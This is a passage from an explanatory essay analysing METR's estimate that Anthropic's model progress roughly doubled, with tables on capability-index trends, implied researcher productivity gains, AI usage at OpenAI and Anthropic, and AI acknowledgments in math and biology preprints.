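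Benchmarks avoid these problems but have others. In July, METR (2026) noted that most tests of AI research skills either have no human results for comparison or have them only for people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. The tasks also tend to resemble textbook exercises. Claude did very well on one when it made a small training program 52 times faster, but an agent could do that without being able to improve code that experts have spent years optimizing.

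### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These weaknesses are a good reason to measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

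METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The result depends heavily on which models the analysis includes and how it fits the trend.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
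| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Or its earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has improved less since then than the index shows, and 1.9 is too high. Because of that second possibility, 1.4 deserves more attention than it has received.

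Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks they also rule out an argument that the public models alone would allow, that Claude Mythos brought a single jump in capability and progress otherwise continued at the old rate.

In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the data also fit a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Some of the past year's gain would then be a one-time improvement, and future progress would be slower than METR's main figure. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are different versions of models already on the graph. If so, they provide less independent evidence than two separate models would.

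Progress can speed up without AI helping with research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability in data from 2023 onward. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People could have developed reasoning models without help from AI, so METR had to do more than show that progress had sped up.

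### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, or about 1.3 times using the 1.4 figure for all developers.

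Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, along with other material, which makes this part of the assessment the hardest to judge from outside. The two had agreed in advance that Anthropic could remove non-public information and that METR could disclose the removals and whether any findings depended on what was removed. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers are very uncertain how to combine it. Seeing the evidence might therefore not settle the matter.

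According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), "most" but not all of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast.

Anthropic had given a lower figure in public, stating in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

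The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the increase plausibly comes from AI. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

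### What a doubled pace implies for researchers

Cotra argues that if AI really doubled the pace of progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to provide half of the progress and AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

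Better algorithms require chips as well as labor. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips follows its earlier trend, the gain in effective labor has to be the square of the gain in algorithms. Cotra uses a two- to threefold gain in algorithms, which would therefore require four to nine times as much effective labor.

The table applies the same reasoning to METR's estimates. The last column shows what happens if labor accounts for only a third of research effort, in which case the gain in algorithms has to be cubed.

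| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithms | Gain in labor if it is half of research effort | Gain in labor if it is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

Cotra adds that the gain has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, because researchers use up easy ideas faster. She thinks the necessary gain may be about tenfold after several months. She compares this to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to hiring ten times as many people, which would not produce ten times as much useful work.

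Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The agreement is weak evidence, because the table's assumptions can produce almost any gain from 3-fold to 125-fold, and METR has good reasons to distrust self-reports. Under these assumptions, though, a fourfold gain in output, the median estimate from March, would not have been enough to produce METR's main result. Either AI's help has grown a lot since then, or AI has contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks. A tenfold gain would meet the threshold of roughly 15% per index point only if it came from few enough points of improvement.

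### A faster pace or a rising one

METR's comparison shows that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but not whether it is still speeding up. By dprkay's account, the trend on Anthropic's index since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before then. Over one year, a constant rate of 29 and a rate that rose steadily from 15 to 43 would both produce a gain of 29 points. Halfway through the year, the rising rate would have produced only 3.5 points less than the constant one, which is hard to detect with a few models released at irregular intervals.

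In the following year, the constant rate would add another 29 points, while the rising rate would add 57. Only the rising rate would match the acceleration that a self-sustaining loop produces, and a loop that later fades could also produce it.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in late September, and METR's estimate six weeks later was 1.9 times. The two estimates differ in method and in the models they cover, so they don't show whether the speed-up grew over those six weeks.

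METR found no obvious bottlenecks that might stop the pace from rising over the next year, Lorica reports. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI, however, expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks in its own research. It also thinks computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear. The two views are compatible if those limits take more than a year to matter.

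Some forecasts extend the recent trend. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Such forecasts deserve some weight, since recent progress surprised even well-informed researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But extrapolating from the automation of familiar tasks assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder, and OpenAI's results on complex inference code give reason to doubt that.

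Better tests would help to distinguish a pace that has increased from one that is still increasing. But the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If models start to reach the top of the existing tests, their scores will rise more slowly even if their abilities improve as fast as before.

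### Activity and progress side by side

The measurements have different baselines and come from two companies, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Measure | Where | Latest data | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per researcher | OpenAI | August 2026 | 124-fold |
| Value of tokens used by the median researcher, since late March | OpenAI | August 2026 | Over 40-fold |
| Agent hours per hour of human work, since before June | OpenAI | August 2026 | Over 3-fold |
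| Code merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold |
| Staff's median estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | Anthropic | March 2026 | 4-fold |
| Experiments per researcher | OpenAI | August 2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Pace of improvement on the capability index, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 1.9-fold |
| The same, with models from all developers | Industry | October 2026 | 1.4-fold |

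The last two rows measure how much faster models improve, while the others measure amounts of work. They are worth comparing because, in the growth equation, the amount of research effort determines the rate of improvement. A company that uses 40 times as many tokens and improves its models twice as fast has gained a lot, but its rate of progress has grown far less than its use of AI.

Dividing one row by another would be misleading. Anthropic's index doesn't measure what OpenAI's tokens achieved. Improvements that researchers made in August may also take months to reach a finished model, so some of the benefit of the summer's rise in agent use may not have appeared yet.

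### Signs of faster research outside AI companies

Published research offers evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company's internal data. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The share can't grow sixfold again, because it would only quadruple if every preprint acknowledged AI. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to mention AI.

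The 6% is more informative because it reflects what AI contributed, not just whether someone used it. It suggests that AI had a substantial role in about one in four of the papers that acknowledged using it. But preprints vary in importance, so even this figure doesn't show how much faster mathematics is advancing.

In biology, Epoch AI found that 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A biologist can use a language model to write code or plan an experiment, but still has to wait for cells to grow. A rise in acknowledgments would therefore be weaker evidence of faster discovery in biology than in mathematics, where AI can do much more of the work on a computer.
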